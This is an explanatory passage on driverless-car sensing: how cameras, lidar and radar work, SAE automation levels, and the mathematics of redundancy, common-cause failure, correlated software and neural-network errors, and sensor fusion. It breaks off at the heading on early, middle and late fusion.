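# Sensor fusion, diverse redundancy and degraded-mode operation in driverless vehicles

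## Why a car without a driver carries three kinds of sensor

A driverless car steers, brakes and keeps track of traffic without a human driver. The hardware and software that together do all the driving are called the automated driving system, or ADS. Waymo, a taxi operator that began as Google's self-driving car project, has the longest record with such cars, at more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (Waymo, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*). Its newest vehicle is a van named the Ojai. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) announced the first public rides in the van, and by August anyone hailing a Waymo in San Francisco, Phoenix or Los Angeles could get one (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

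The Ojai carries 23 cameras, lidars (laser range-finders) and radars, with deliberately overlapping views. Each kind of sensor works on different physics. If something such as darkness, dirt or a dead circuit disables one kind, the others are meant to keep working so that the car can still bring itself to a safe stop.

### What each sensor measures

A camera emits no signal of its own. Its lens focuses light from the surroundings through a mosaic of color filters onto a chip of light-sensitive pixels, and a processor turns the raw readings into a picture. The camera directly measures the brightness and color of the light arriving from each direction, but not distance, so a small car nearby and a large truck far away can fill the same patch of pixels. Software has to infer depth, for example from the usual size of objects or from how they shift as the car moves, and speed from the differences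 between successive frames. But the picture contains details that the other sensors cannot supply, such as the color of a traffic light or the wording on a temporary sign.

Lidar supplies its own light. In the common design, a laser emits a short pulse and a detector times the echo. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. An echo from 150 meters away returns after one microsecond. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimeters, so the electronics have to be very fast. A spinning rotor or a tiny moving mirror points the beam in one direction after another, millions of times per second according to Waymo (2020). This produces a point cloud, a set of points in space that each have a measured direction and distance. The point cloud gives an object's shape and position directly, but software has to infer what the object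 is (a cyclist, a mailbox) and calculate its speed from its movement between scans. Some lidars send a continuous beam of varying frequency instead of pulses and can measure speed directly.

Waymo says lidar measures distance with millimeter precision. A millimeter corresponds to about seven trillionths of a second of travel time. In an earlier account of the same generation of sensors, Waymo said centimeter-scale accuracy is what matters near pedestrians and opening car doors. The centimeter figure is safer to rely on, and that accuracy is enough for driving.

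Radar does with radio waves roughly what lidar does with light. Car radars typically transmit at 77 to 79 gigahertz, where the wavelength is just under 4 millimeters. A common type sends a tone that rises steadily in frequency. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved to a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies is proportional to the distance. Motion also changes the echo's frequency. This Doppler shift equals 2v/λ for an object approaching at speed v, where λ is the wavelength. A car approaching at 10 meters per second shifts a 77-gigahertz echo by about 5 kilohertz, which is easy to measure, so radar can measure speed without comparing successive pictures. However, it measures only speed along the line of sight, and a pedestrian walking straight across the beam produces almost no shift.

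Radar measures direction poorly. The smallest angle that an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 centimeters wide, that is about two degrees, or 4 meters at a distance of 100 meters, enough to merge a person with the parked car beside them. Lidar produces a much sharper picture because its light has a wavelength thousands of times shorter. Imaging radars narrow the gap with more antennas and more computing. Radio waves also bounce off surfaces on their way back and produce ghost targets, objects that appear where nothing is. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list these reflections and interference from other radars among radar's characteristic problems.

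| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Highest | High | Coarse |
| Range (distance to an object) | Inferred | Measured | Measured |
| Velocity | Inferred from successive frames | Usually inferred from successive scans | Measured along the line of sight |
| Color | Yes | No | No |
| Darkness | Needs street lamps or headlights | Works normally | Works normally |
| Glare | Can wash out the picture | Mostly unaffected; very reflective signs can distort the points | Unaffected |

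The table describes sensors that are working properly in clear air. Fog and rain change the ranking because they weaken light far more than they weaken radio waves.

### One real suite

Waymo says its sixth-generation system, used on the Ojai, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and an array of external microphones, with overlapping fields of view all around the vehicle out to 500 meters. The cameras use a 17-megapixel chip. Waymo says this resolution lets the vehicle use fewer than half as many cameras as the previous generation, and that the chip can pick out details in deep shadow while headlights shine straight into it. Built-in cleaning systems clear raindrops, grime and ice off the cameras. Short-range lidars cover the same area as the cameras close to the car, so that software can attach a measured distance to objects in the image. The radars are imaging radars. The microphones sit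 around the central sensor dome, where there is less wind noise, and often pick up a siren and its direction of travel before the emergency vehicle comes into view. All of this is the manufacturer's own description. The 500-meter figure is for the whole suite, without a breakdown by sensor or object size, so it gives little indication of how far ahead the car can detect, say, a tire lying on a dark freeway.

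### Nobody to hand the wheel to

Many ordinary cars now have cameras and radars that help with steering and braking, but they have far less equipment than driverless cars. The difference is due to what happens when the equipment can no longer do its job. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the engineering society SAE International, sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to who does which part of the driving. With a Level 2 system, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over at once when necessary. A Level 3 system does all the driving, but someone must be ready to respond when it issues a request to intervene. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 3 car's radar fails, and the car slows down and keeps driving for several seconds to give the person time to take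 the wheel.

At Level 4, which includes Waymo's cars, no such person exists. The ADS must itself perform the fallback, which brings the vehicle to a minimal-risk condition (a stable, stopped state) after a failure or when it leaves the conditions it can handle. In SAE International's examples, one car loses its main electrical supply and switches to a backup source to reach that state, and another loses a computing module and engages a spare.

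Before developing a car without a driver, Waymo tested a system in 2012 that drove itself in a single freeway lane and relied on a human to take control at a moment's notice. Waymo reports that the people in the driver's seat trusted the system too much and did not watch the road closely enough to take over safely. This is the company's own summary of an internal test. It gives no figures, and it favors the product the company went on to build. Still, it is plausible that the more of the driving a system does, the less a person knows about the scene when they have to take over.

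In a car with driver assistance, the driver's eyes are already a second sensor of a different kind. A car without a driver has to carry its own replacement for them. If a sensor fails, the car has to notice the failure and keep detecting what is in front of it until it stops. A car traveling at 30 meters per second (67 miles per hour) that brakes firmly, at 5 meters per second squared, needs six seconds and 90 meters to stop. Pulling over to the shoulder takes longer.

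The Level 4 obligation applies only within the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions in which the ADS is meant to drive. An ODD can be very narrow. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that may run only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Level 5 would have no such limits, apart from conditions that would also stop a human driver. A narrower ODD makes the problem easier, and staying within it is itself a safeguard. ISO (2022), the international standards body, also includes the state of the ADS in the ODD, including its computing and sensing capabilities. Under that definition, a car with a blinded sensor may be outside its ODD even if the road and weather have not changed.

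The manufacturer assigns a system's SAE level, such as Level 4. The level describes how the system is designed to share driving with a human, not how well it performs its role, so the label alone is no evidence that a car's fallback works.

### Broken parts and working parts that fall short

A sensor can create a hazard in two ways, and the car industry has a separate standard for each. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually called ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its basic concept is the fault, an abnormal condition in a component that can lead to failure. If the laser in a lidar loses power, that fault leads to an error (missing or wrong distances), which may lead to a failure, in which the lidar no longer works as required.

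A camera can work exactly as built and still produce a useless picture in thick fog. This kind of shortfall is a performance limitation, and it falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which excludes the faults covered by ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, the fog is a triggering condition because it exposes a weakness that the camera already had. Software can have such weaknesses too. ISO explicitly includes the shortcomings of machine-learned algorithms, so a neural network's failure to recognize an overturned truck also belongs here, even if all the car's hardware is working.

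The line between faults and such shortcomings is not entirely clear. ISO concedes that the shortcomings could be considered a kind of systematic fault, and Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for both because both corrupt the sensor's output and the two often interact. The distinction is still useful to designers because the remedies differ.

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. Duplicating a component works well against random faults. If one of two identical cameras fails, the other keeps working. But the second camera doesn't help in fog, because it has the same limitation as the first. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause. The usual remedy is diverse redundancy, which uses components that do the same job on different principles, chosen so that one cause is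 unlikely to disable all of them.

Nuclear engineers have worked with these ideas for decades. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), quotes a rule that every reactor design must have two independent systems for controlling the chain reaction, based on different design principles, and that one must use control rods. If the rods stick, a second set might stick for the same reason, whereas boron dissolved in the cooling water, the usual second system in pressurized water reactors, cannot. The guide also warns that redundant digital systems remain exposed if they have identical designs, run identical copies of software, or depend on each other in unidentified ways, a danger that grows when they share networks or power supplies. NRC concluded from operating experience and risk studies that common-cause failures are a significant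 reason why safety systems are sometimes unavailable.

Diverse backups often cover only part of what the main system does. Under the reactor rule, the second system must at least handle planned, normal changes in power, but it need not do everything the first one does. The same applies to cars. A car with cameras, lidars and radars can have three channels for detecting a pedestrian on the road ahead, where a channel is a chain from sensor to conclusion that can detect a hazard without help from another chain. For a red traffic light it has only cameras, since a stored map can provide the light's expected location but not its color. A second camera guards against a broken one but may not help when the sun is low behind the signal. Waymo describes its sensors as both complementary and redundant, but to the extent that each kind supplies something the others lack, the others cannot replace it.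 One therefore has to assess redundancy separately for each thing the car must detect.

Spares of any kind are arranged in parallel, while defense in depth places several safeguards in sequence, so that a hazard must get past all of them to do harm. Under the definition for nuclear plants in NRC's *Defense in depth*, the layers should be independent, and the design should not rely exclusively on any one of them, however robust.

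A driverless car's first protection is its use of different kinds of sensor, which are less likely to all miss the same hazard. Software then combines their data into one description of the surroundings, which must remain reliable when rain, fog, snow or dust makes the data worse. The car also monitors itself for sensors that have failed or been blinded. If it finds one, it can continue in a degraded mode, driving under tighter limits, or the operator can pause the fleet. When continuing is no longer safe, the car brings itself to a minimal-risk stop. Because some causes disable or mislead several sensors at once and can defeat more than one of these protections, others don't rely on the sensors alone. Waymo runs a separate onboard check that compares every path the driving software proposes with physical limits and traffic law, and remote assistance staff can advise a stuck vehicle without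 steering or braking it.

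## The arithmetic of independent failures, and what correlation does to it

The case for carrying several kinds of sensor is that, if they fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. Suppose that one channel misses an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, a probability p of 10⁻⁴. If a second channel misses just as often and independently of the first, both miss the same obstacle with probability p², or 10⁻⁸, which is once in 100 million encounters. With n such channels the probability is pⁿ, so a third would reduce it to 10⁻¹². Reducing a single channel's miss rate by a factor of 10,000 is usually much harder than adding a second channel.

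This product rule gives the probability that every channel misses, so it applies to a car that brakes when any one channel reports an obstacle. Such a car also brakes for every channel's false alarms. If two of the three channels must agree before the car brakes, the probability of a miss rises from p³ to about 3p², here 3 × 10⁻⁸.

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a position paper from the chipmaker Intel, applies the rule to a car with one channel of cameras and another of lidar and radar. If each channel averages 10,000 hours between dangerous failures, Weast estimates that both fail together once in 10⁸ hours, and calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver. (Weast's own figure for human drivers, one injury crash per 50,000 hours, implies 2,000 times.) The calculation also treats each hour as a single trial, which is arbitrary. If each failure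 lasts one second, two failures overlap about once in 180 billion hours. If each lasts ten hours, until a mechanic repairs the sensor, they overlap about once in 5 million hours. So even if the failures are fully independent, the benefit of a second channel depends heavily on how soon a person or the system detects that the first has failed.

### What independence would save in testing

Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed to demonstrate safety. If the true failure probability is p, the probability of seeing no failures in N trials is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e⁻ᵖᴺ and falls to 5% when pN reaches about 3. N trials without a failure therefore support, at 95% confidence, a failure probability below about 3/N.

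Showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ directly takes 300 million trials without a failure. With two independent channels, testers only have to show 10⁻⁴ for each. That takes about 37,000 failure-free trials per channel, rather than 30,000, because both claims have to hold at once. The total is 74,000 trials, about 4,000 times fewer than the direct test requires.

Engineers do test on the smaller of these scales. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that 99% confidence in a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000 failure-free demands, and report that the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was tested in this way.

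*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) starts from the death rate on German roads in 2019, about one for every 250 million kilometers driven. Showing that a driverless car matches that rate would take about 750 million kilometers without a death. Waymo's 200 million miles are about 320 million kilometers, less than half that distance, and strictly speaking, every software update restarts the count.

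Gottschalk and colleagues want a driverless car to be 10 to 100 times safer than a human driver, and they allow perception to account for between a tenth and a half of the remaining risk. They acknowledge that these figures are guesses. Even on their most favorable assumptions, testers would need 1.5 trillion hand-labeled images, which would cost more than a trillion euros, in a year when Germany's economy produced 3.5 trillion. With two independent channels, the requirement falls to 52 million images, and with three it falls to 1.5 million, which a large company could afford.

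### Correlation and the shared-cause fraction

All of these savings disappear quickly if the channels tend to fail together. For two channels with the same failure probability, the full formula is

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if a failure of one channel gives no information about the other, and 1 if they always fail together. With p = 10⁻⁴:

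| Correlation ρ | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.6 | about 6 × 10⁻⁵ |

A correlation of 0.01, negligible in most fields, makes joint failure here a hundred times more likely. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that the second channel fails given that the first has. That chance rises from 1 in 10,000 under independence to 1 in 100 at ρ = 0.01. To keep most of the benefit of a second channel, ρ has to be about as small as p. Gottschalk and colleagues find that at ρ = 0.01 their two-channel test needs at least 37 billion images instead of 52 million, and they remark that correlations this low are rare in nature.

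Safety engineers in other industries more often work with the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model splits the failures of each channel into two parts. A fraction β comes from shared causes, each of which disables all the channels at once, and the rest are independent. For two channels,

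P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 10⁻⁴ and β = 5%, the shared part is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the independent part only 9 × 10⁻⁹. A third channel would shrink the independent part further but leave the shared part unchanged. Past a certain point, then, adding channels achieves almost nothing, and the money is better spent on making the existing ones more independent.

Choosing β is difficult. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has a checklist of 37 questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. The answers give a value between 1% and 10% for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. An older checklist, from 1987, gives values from 0.1% to 30%. The model also suits identical channels best. Engineers can use an average failure rate for channels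 that differ, but the result may be unrealistic if one fails far more often than another, as a camera might compared with a radar in fog.

A shared cause does not always disable every channel. The risk models that NRC describes for nuclear plants usually add a second parameter, γ, the chance that a cause shared by two components also disables a third. For three channels, the floor is then about βγp instead of βp. A car designer would want this parameter to account for causes that blind the camera and lidar but spare the radar.

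Using different designs does not reduce β to zero. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing that seals the pump shaft failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. The pumps themselves were similar even though their drives differed. The NRC advises its analysts against modeling such subcomponents separately because the data are so sparse, and acknowledges that this may understate the risk.

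### How fog creates correlation

Bad weather alone can cause correlated failures in sensors that share no parts. The following numbers are invented, but the effect is general.

Suppose two sensors each miss an obstacle with probability 10⁻⁴ in clear air and 10⁻¹ in fog, the car meets fog 1% of the time, and the two miss independently within each kind of weather. Each sensor's average miss rate is 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻¹, or about 1.1 × 10⁻³. If the misses were independent overall, the joint rate would be the square of this, 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. But in fog both miss with probability 10⁻², so fog alone contributes 0.01 × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴. The true joint rate is about 80 times the product of the averages, even though the correlation ρ between the misses is only 0.09.

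Testers who went out only on clear days would make an even larger error, because they would measure 10⁻⁴ for each sensor, multiply these figures, and get a result that is wrong by a factor of 10,000.

The obvious repair is to replace one of the two with a sensor that copes better with fog. The first sensor stays the same throughout this table:

| Second sensor | Its average miss rate | Product of the averages | True joint rate |
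|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness: 10⁻¹ in fog | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mild weakness: 10⁻³ in fog | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unaffected by fog: 10⁻⁴ always | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Weak in tunnels instead: 10⁻¹ there (1% of the time), 10⁻⁴ elsewhere | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The sensor with a mild weakness cuts the joint failure rate a hundredfold, but that rate is still about eight times the product of the two sensors' individual failure rates, because both sensors get worse in the same weather. The product rule is exact only if fog does not affect one of the sensors.

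The sensor in the last row, which is weak in tunnels, has the same average miss rate as the one that shares the first sensor's weakness. But provided the car never meets fog inside a tunnel, pairing this sensor with the first gives a joint miss rate nearly 500 times lower than the pair with a shared weakness, and lower than independence would predict. A second sensor's value therefore depends more on when it misses than on its average miss rate.

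Another remedy is to restrict the conditions in which the car drives. If it avoids fog altogether, the original pair's joint failure probability returns to 10⁻⁸ for the remaining driving. A narrower ODD in effect restores independence, as long as the car can recognize fog before entering it.

### Why separately written programs fail together

The general theory behind the fog example comes from software. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make programs very reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. They hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes.

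Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this does not follow. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on it. This is in effect the difficulty of the input. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so on any particular input they are independent. Averaged over all the inputs that turn up in use, however,

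P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. In the fog example, the squared mean is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the variance is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the variance accounts for nearly all of the joint failures.

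They also estimated the error from assuming independence, using a hypothetical spread of difficulty that they thought was reasonable. Majority voting among five versions reduced failures about a hundredfold, while the independence formula predicted a reduction of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting the probability of failure below 10⁻⁹ took seventeen versions instead of the five needed under independence.

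Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, then let the versions come from different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is negative when conditions that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, as in the tunnel row of the table. Negative covariance is the best theoretical argument for mixing cameras, lidar and radar instead of installing three of the same sensor.

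In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way for anyone to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also pointed out that pairing A with a very different B can be worse than using two versions of A if B fails often enough overall.

Their warning about instruments that work on different physical principles applies to cars. Such instruments are less likely to fail together, but designers still have to write software to interpret the readings, and using different physical principles does not guarantee that the designers' mistakes will be independent. A lidar and a camera may share nothing until each feeds a neural network, but the same company may have trained both networks on the same streets, with the same assumptions about what a pedestrian looks like.

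### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in software in 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote separately from a single specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Programs entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

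Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. Given the individual failure rates, about 127 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed.

The shared mistakes were not careless. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in pure mathematics but goes wrong at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two possible arrangements. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities.

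Redundancy still helped. When Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes with majority voting, the average failure rate fell about 17-fold, from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁵. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen more than 600-fold, to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. These are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some of the groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

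Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the critics at length but is one side's account. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that their own more disciplined experiments had found hardly any identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that those experiments had never tested for statistical independence. They also said that counting identical faults was not enough, because in their own programs faults in seemingly unrelated places had often caused failures on the same input. They cited a NASA study, in which one of the critics had taken part, of 20 programs from four universities. Those programs were developed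 in much the same way as the critics' own, and the study also rejected independence.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on independence, because nobody in the exchange produced a set of programs that passed the test for it. The complaint about process is still a fair reason not to apply their numbers elsewhere.

Knight and Leveson and their critics also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic held that if most of the versions fail but give different wrong answers, the voter can detect the disagreement, so the system has not produced a wrong result. Knight and Leveson answered that a system with no answer has also failed. Which definition is better depends on the machine. Some railway signals can turn red when two programs disagree, and the trains wait. A car on a freeway needs several more seconds of reliable sensing to stop, so the stricter definition seems right for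 cars.

Interest in the method faded, partly because writing every program several times is expensive. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to try the method again.

### Neural networks that make the same mistakes

A driverless car recognizes objects with neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following handwritten rules, so one could hope that their failures would be less alike than those of handwritten programs. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this on two small image collections, one of handwritten letters and the other of color photographs of animals and machines. They trained pairs of simple networks and varied whether the two shared training images, architecture and the method of setting initial weights.

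When the two networks shared the same architecture, initial weights and training images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. Using separate training images lowered the correlation most, but even when all three differed it was still 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. The networks that differed in all three each misread about 10% of the letters. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1% of letters, but at a correlation of 0.58 both are wrong on about 6.5%.

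The researchers also sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were. Among the most uncertain eighth, the correlation for the most diverse pairs fell to about 0.25. Among the most confident eighth it was close to 1, so when one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. If this held on the road it would be a problem, because a car has little basis for detecting an error when both channels agree and are confident. Some of the correlation may come from labeling errors, though, because two networks that classify a mislabeled image correctly both count as wrong.

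Gottschalk and colleagues tried to make two networks' errors less correlated by training each with a penalty for agreeing with the other's wrong answers. A light penalty lowered the correlation for letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A heavy penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. That loss outweighs the benefit of lower correlation, because two networks that are each wrong 28% of the time would both be wrong on 8% of the letters even if their errors were uncorrelated, which is more than for the original pair.

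In a toy approximation to different sensors, the researchers turned handwritten digits into three-dimensional clouds of points and trained five networks, each of which saw the digits flattened from a different angle. Ordinary training gave an average correlation of only about 0.25, and the penalty added nothing useful. Varying the inputs therefore did much more for independence than varying the networks had. Still, at least one of the five was right 97% of the time, whereas independence would have given almost 100%. The researchers estimated that the lowest correlations they saw would cut the amount of test data needed by a factor of ten at most.

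This is an early, small-scale result, and the researchers say it does not apply directly to camera, lidar and radar. Their networks were wrong on 10 to 30% of images, and the correlation between frequent errors may be quite different from the correlation between rare ones. Real sensors differ far more than two views of the same digit, which should help, but they also face conditions that the digit images did not include, such as fog and half-hidden pedestrians. It would be reckless to use a correlation of 0.25 or 0.6 in a calculation about a real car, but assuming zero correlation is no better supported.

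### Measuring the correlation

Gottschalk and colleagues show that measuring the correlation on the actual car takes so much data that testers could use it to test the whole system directly. If two channels miss independently at 10⁻⁴ each, both miss together once in 100 million encounters. Testers therefore need hundreds of millions of encounters before the absence of joint misses is meaningful evidence of independence. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that no experiment can justify assuming independence at very high reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

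Finding a large correlation is much easier than proving that a correlation is tiny. In the fog example, the channels miss together once in 10,000 encounters during random driving, but they would do so about three times in 300 separate encounters in fog. Software testers divide inputs into classes and test each separately. A car company can do the same with fog, night rain or low sun, and compare the channels' misses in each condition.

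Testing cannot reveal a condition that nobody thought to try. Knight and Leveson cite a later study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind coincident failures. They attribute this to test writers tending to overlook the same cases as programmers.

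## How data from the sensors are combined

Sensor fusion combines the output of cameras, lidars and radars into one description of the surroundings, which the rest of the driving software uses to plan a path. The fusion method affects redundancy as well as accuracy. If all the data pass through one neural network before the software recognizes a pedestrian, the sensors share a single channel, and their failure probabilities can no longer be multiplied as if they were independent.

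### From separate readings to tracked objects

*Redundant Perception and State Estimation for Reliable Autonomous Racing* (Gosala, Bühler and colleagues, 2018) describes the whole sequence for a driverless race car from ETH Zürich. The car reached 90 kilometers per hour on tracks marked with blue and yellow cones. A track without traffic is much simpler than a street, but a driverless taxi's software has to go through the same steps.

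The software first time-stamps each measurement, because the sensors work at different rates and some data take longer to process. At top speed the race car covers 2.5 meters in a tenth of a second, so an observation that old puts a cone 2.5 meters too far away. The software corrects this by moving each observation forward along the car's estimated path. The car also moves while the lidar beam sweeps, which distorts each scan. Correcting for that motion cut the distortion from as much as 2 meters to 2.6 centimeters.

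The measurements then need a common coordinate frame. Each sensor measures from its own mounting point and angle, so the software rotates and shifts the results into positions relative to the car. Time stamping and alignment depend on accurate clocks and calibration, so an error in either affects every later step.

The next step is association, which means deciding which measurements belong to the same object. The closest match in meters is not always the right one, because a sensor can be precise in one direction and vague in another. Suppose a radar echo lies 2 meters to the side of a car that the lidar has found 100 meters ahead. The radar's beam is so wide at that range that both could easily come from the same car. If the two differ by 2 meters in distance, which radar measures well, they probably come from different objects. Software handles this with the Mahalanobis distance, which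 counts standard deviations (typical errors) instead of meters. Along one direction it is

d = |x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two measurements and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. With a sideways radar error of 2 meters, the first gap is about one standard deviation. With distance errors of 0.10 meters for the lidar and 0.30 for the radar, the second is more than six. Gosala and colleagues matched each observed cone to the nearest cone on the map by this measure, and if no match was likely enough, the software added a new cone. On a street a wrong match can be worse than an imprecise one, because merging a pedestrian with the parked car beside them removes the pedestrian from the description.

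After association, the software combines the matched measurements and tracks each object over time. Many trackers use a Kalman filter or a variant of it. The filter predicts an object's current position from its last position and speed, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.20 meters and the measurement 0.10, the estimate moves 80% of the way from the prediction to the measurement. Tracking also provides the object's speed, and it keeps a cyclist in the description for a moment while a van hides them. But the prediction becomes less certain with each step without a measurement, so it cannot make up for a lost sensor for long.

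### Weighing one measurement against another

The standard rule for combining two measurements weights each by the inverse of its variance, the square of its standard deviation:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

For a lidar with an error of 0.10 meters and a radar with an error of 0.30, the inverse variances are 100 and about 11, so the lidar gets 90% of the weight and the radar 10%. If the lidar measures 50.0 meters and the radar 50.4, the combined distance is 50.04 meters. Its error is about 0.095 meters, so the radar adds almost nothing to the lidar's distance measurement when both detect an object. The radar is useful because it measures speed and still works when the lidar does not.

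The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but they often aren't, because both measurements depend on the same estimate of the car's own motion. If that estimate is 1 meter per second too high and both measurements are a tenth of a second old, correcting for the delay shifts both by 10 centimeters in the same direction. With the weights above and a correlation of ρ between the errors, the true variance is 0.009 + 0.0054ρ. Above a correlation of about 0.19, the average is less accurate than the lidar alone. At a correlation of 1, the true error is 0.12 meters, while the software still reports 0.095.

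If engineers knew the correlation, they could correct the weights, but usually they do not. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a remedy in 1997, covariance intersection. It replaces the second formula with

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

Here P₁ and P₂ are covariance matrices, which describe how large the errors are in each direction, and ω is a number between 0 and 1 that the software chooses to make the result as precise as possible. The ordinary rule adds the information from both sources in full, whereas covariance intersection adds only a share of each. The shares add up to one, so information common to both sources is never counted twice. The stated uncertainty of the result is therefore never too small, whatever the correlation, provided the stated uncertainty of each input was not too small.

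For the lidar and radar distances, this means keeping the lidar's 0.10 meters and ignoring the radar. The method is more useful when two sensors have different strengths. Suppose a camera locates a car to within 0.2 meters sideways but 4 meters in distance, and a radar locates it to within 3 meters sideways but 0.3 meters in distance. If their errors are assumed to be independent, the combined errors are 0.20 meters sideways and 0.30 meters in distance. Covariance intersection with ω = ½ gives the same position with larger error estimates, 0.28 and 0.42 meters. If the errors are in fact independent, the driverless car keeps slightly more clearance than it needs.

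### Deciding whether anything is there

Deciding whether an object is present calls for different arithmetic. Suppose a camera's detector and a lidar's each start from even odds and give a 90% probability that there is an obstacle ahead, which is odds of 9 to 1. If their evidence is independent, the odds multiply to 81 to 1, or about 98.8%. But if both detections rest on the same evidence, as when two networks process the same camera image, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 90%. A cautious rule averages the logarithms of the odds instead of adding them, which gives 90% in both cases. This rule is the counterpart of covariance intersection for probabilities.

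The result also depends on how likely an obstacle was to begin with, and most of the road is empty most of the time. If an obstacle is present in 1% of cases, the same evidence from one sensor raises the probability to 8%. Matching evidence from two independent sensors raises it to 45%, and from three to 88%.

A fusion program also has to distinguish a sensor that detects a clear road from one that cannot detect anything. If a mud-covered camera gives a 90% probability that the road is clear, it cancels the lidar's 90% probability of an obstacle and leaves even odds. A blinded sensor should instead contribute odds of 1 to 1, which leave the lidar's result unchanged.

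### Early, middle and late fusion

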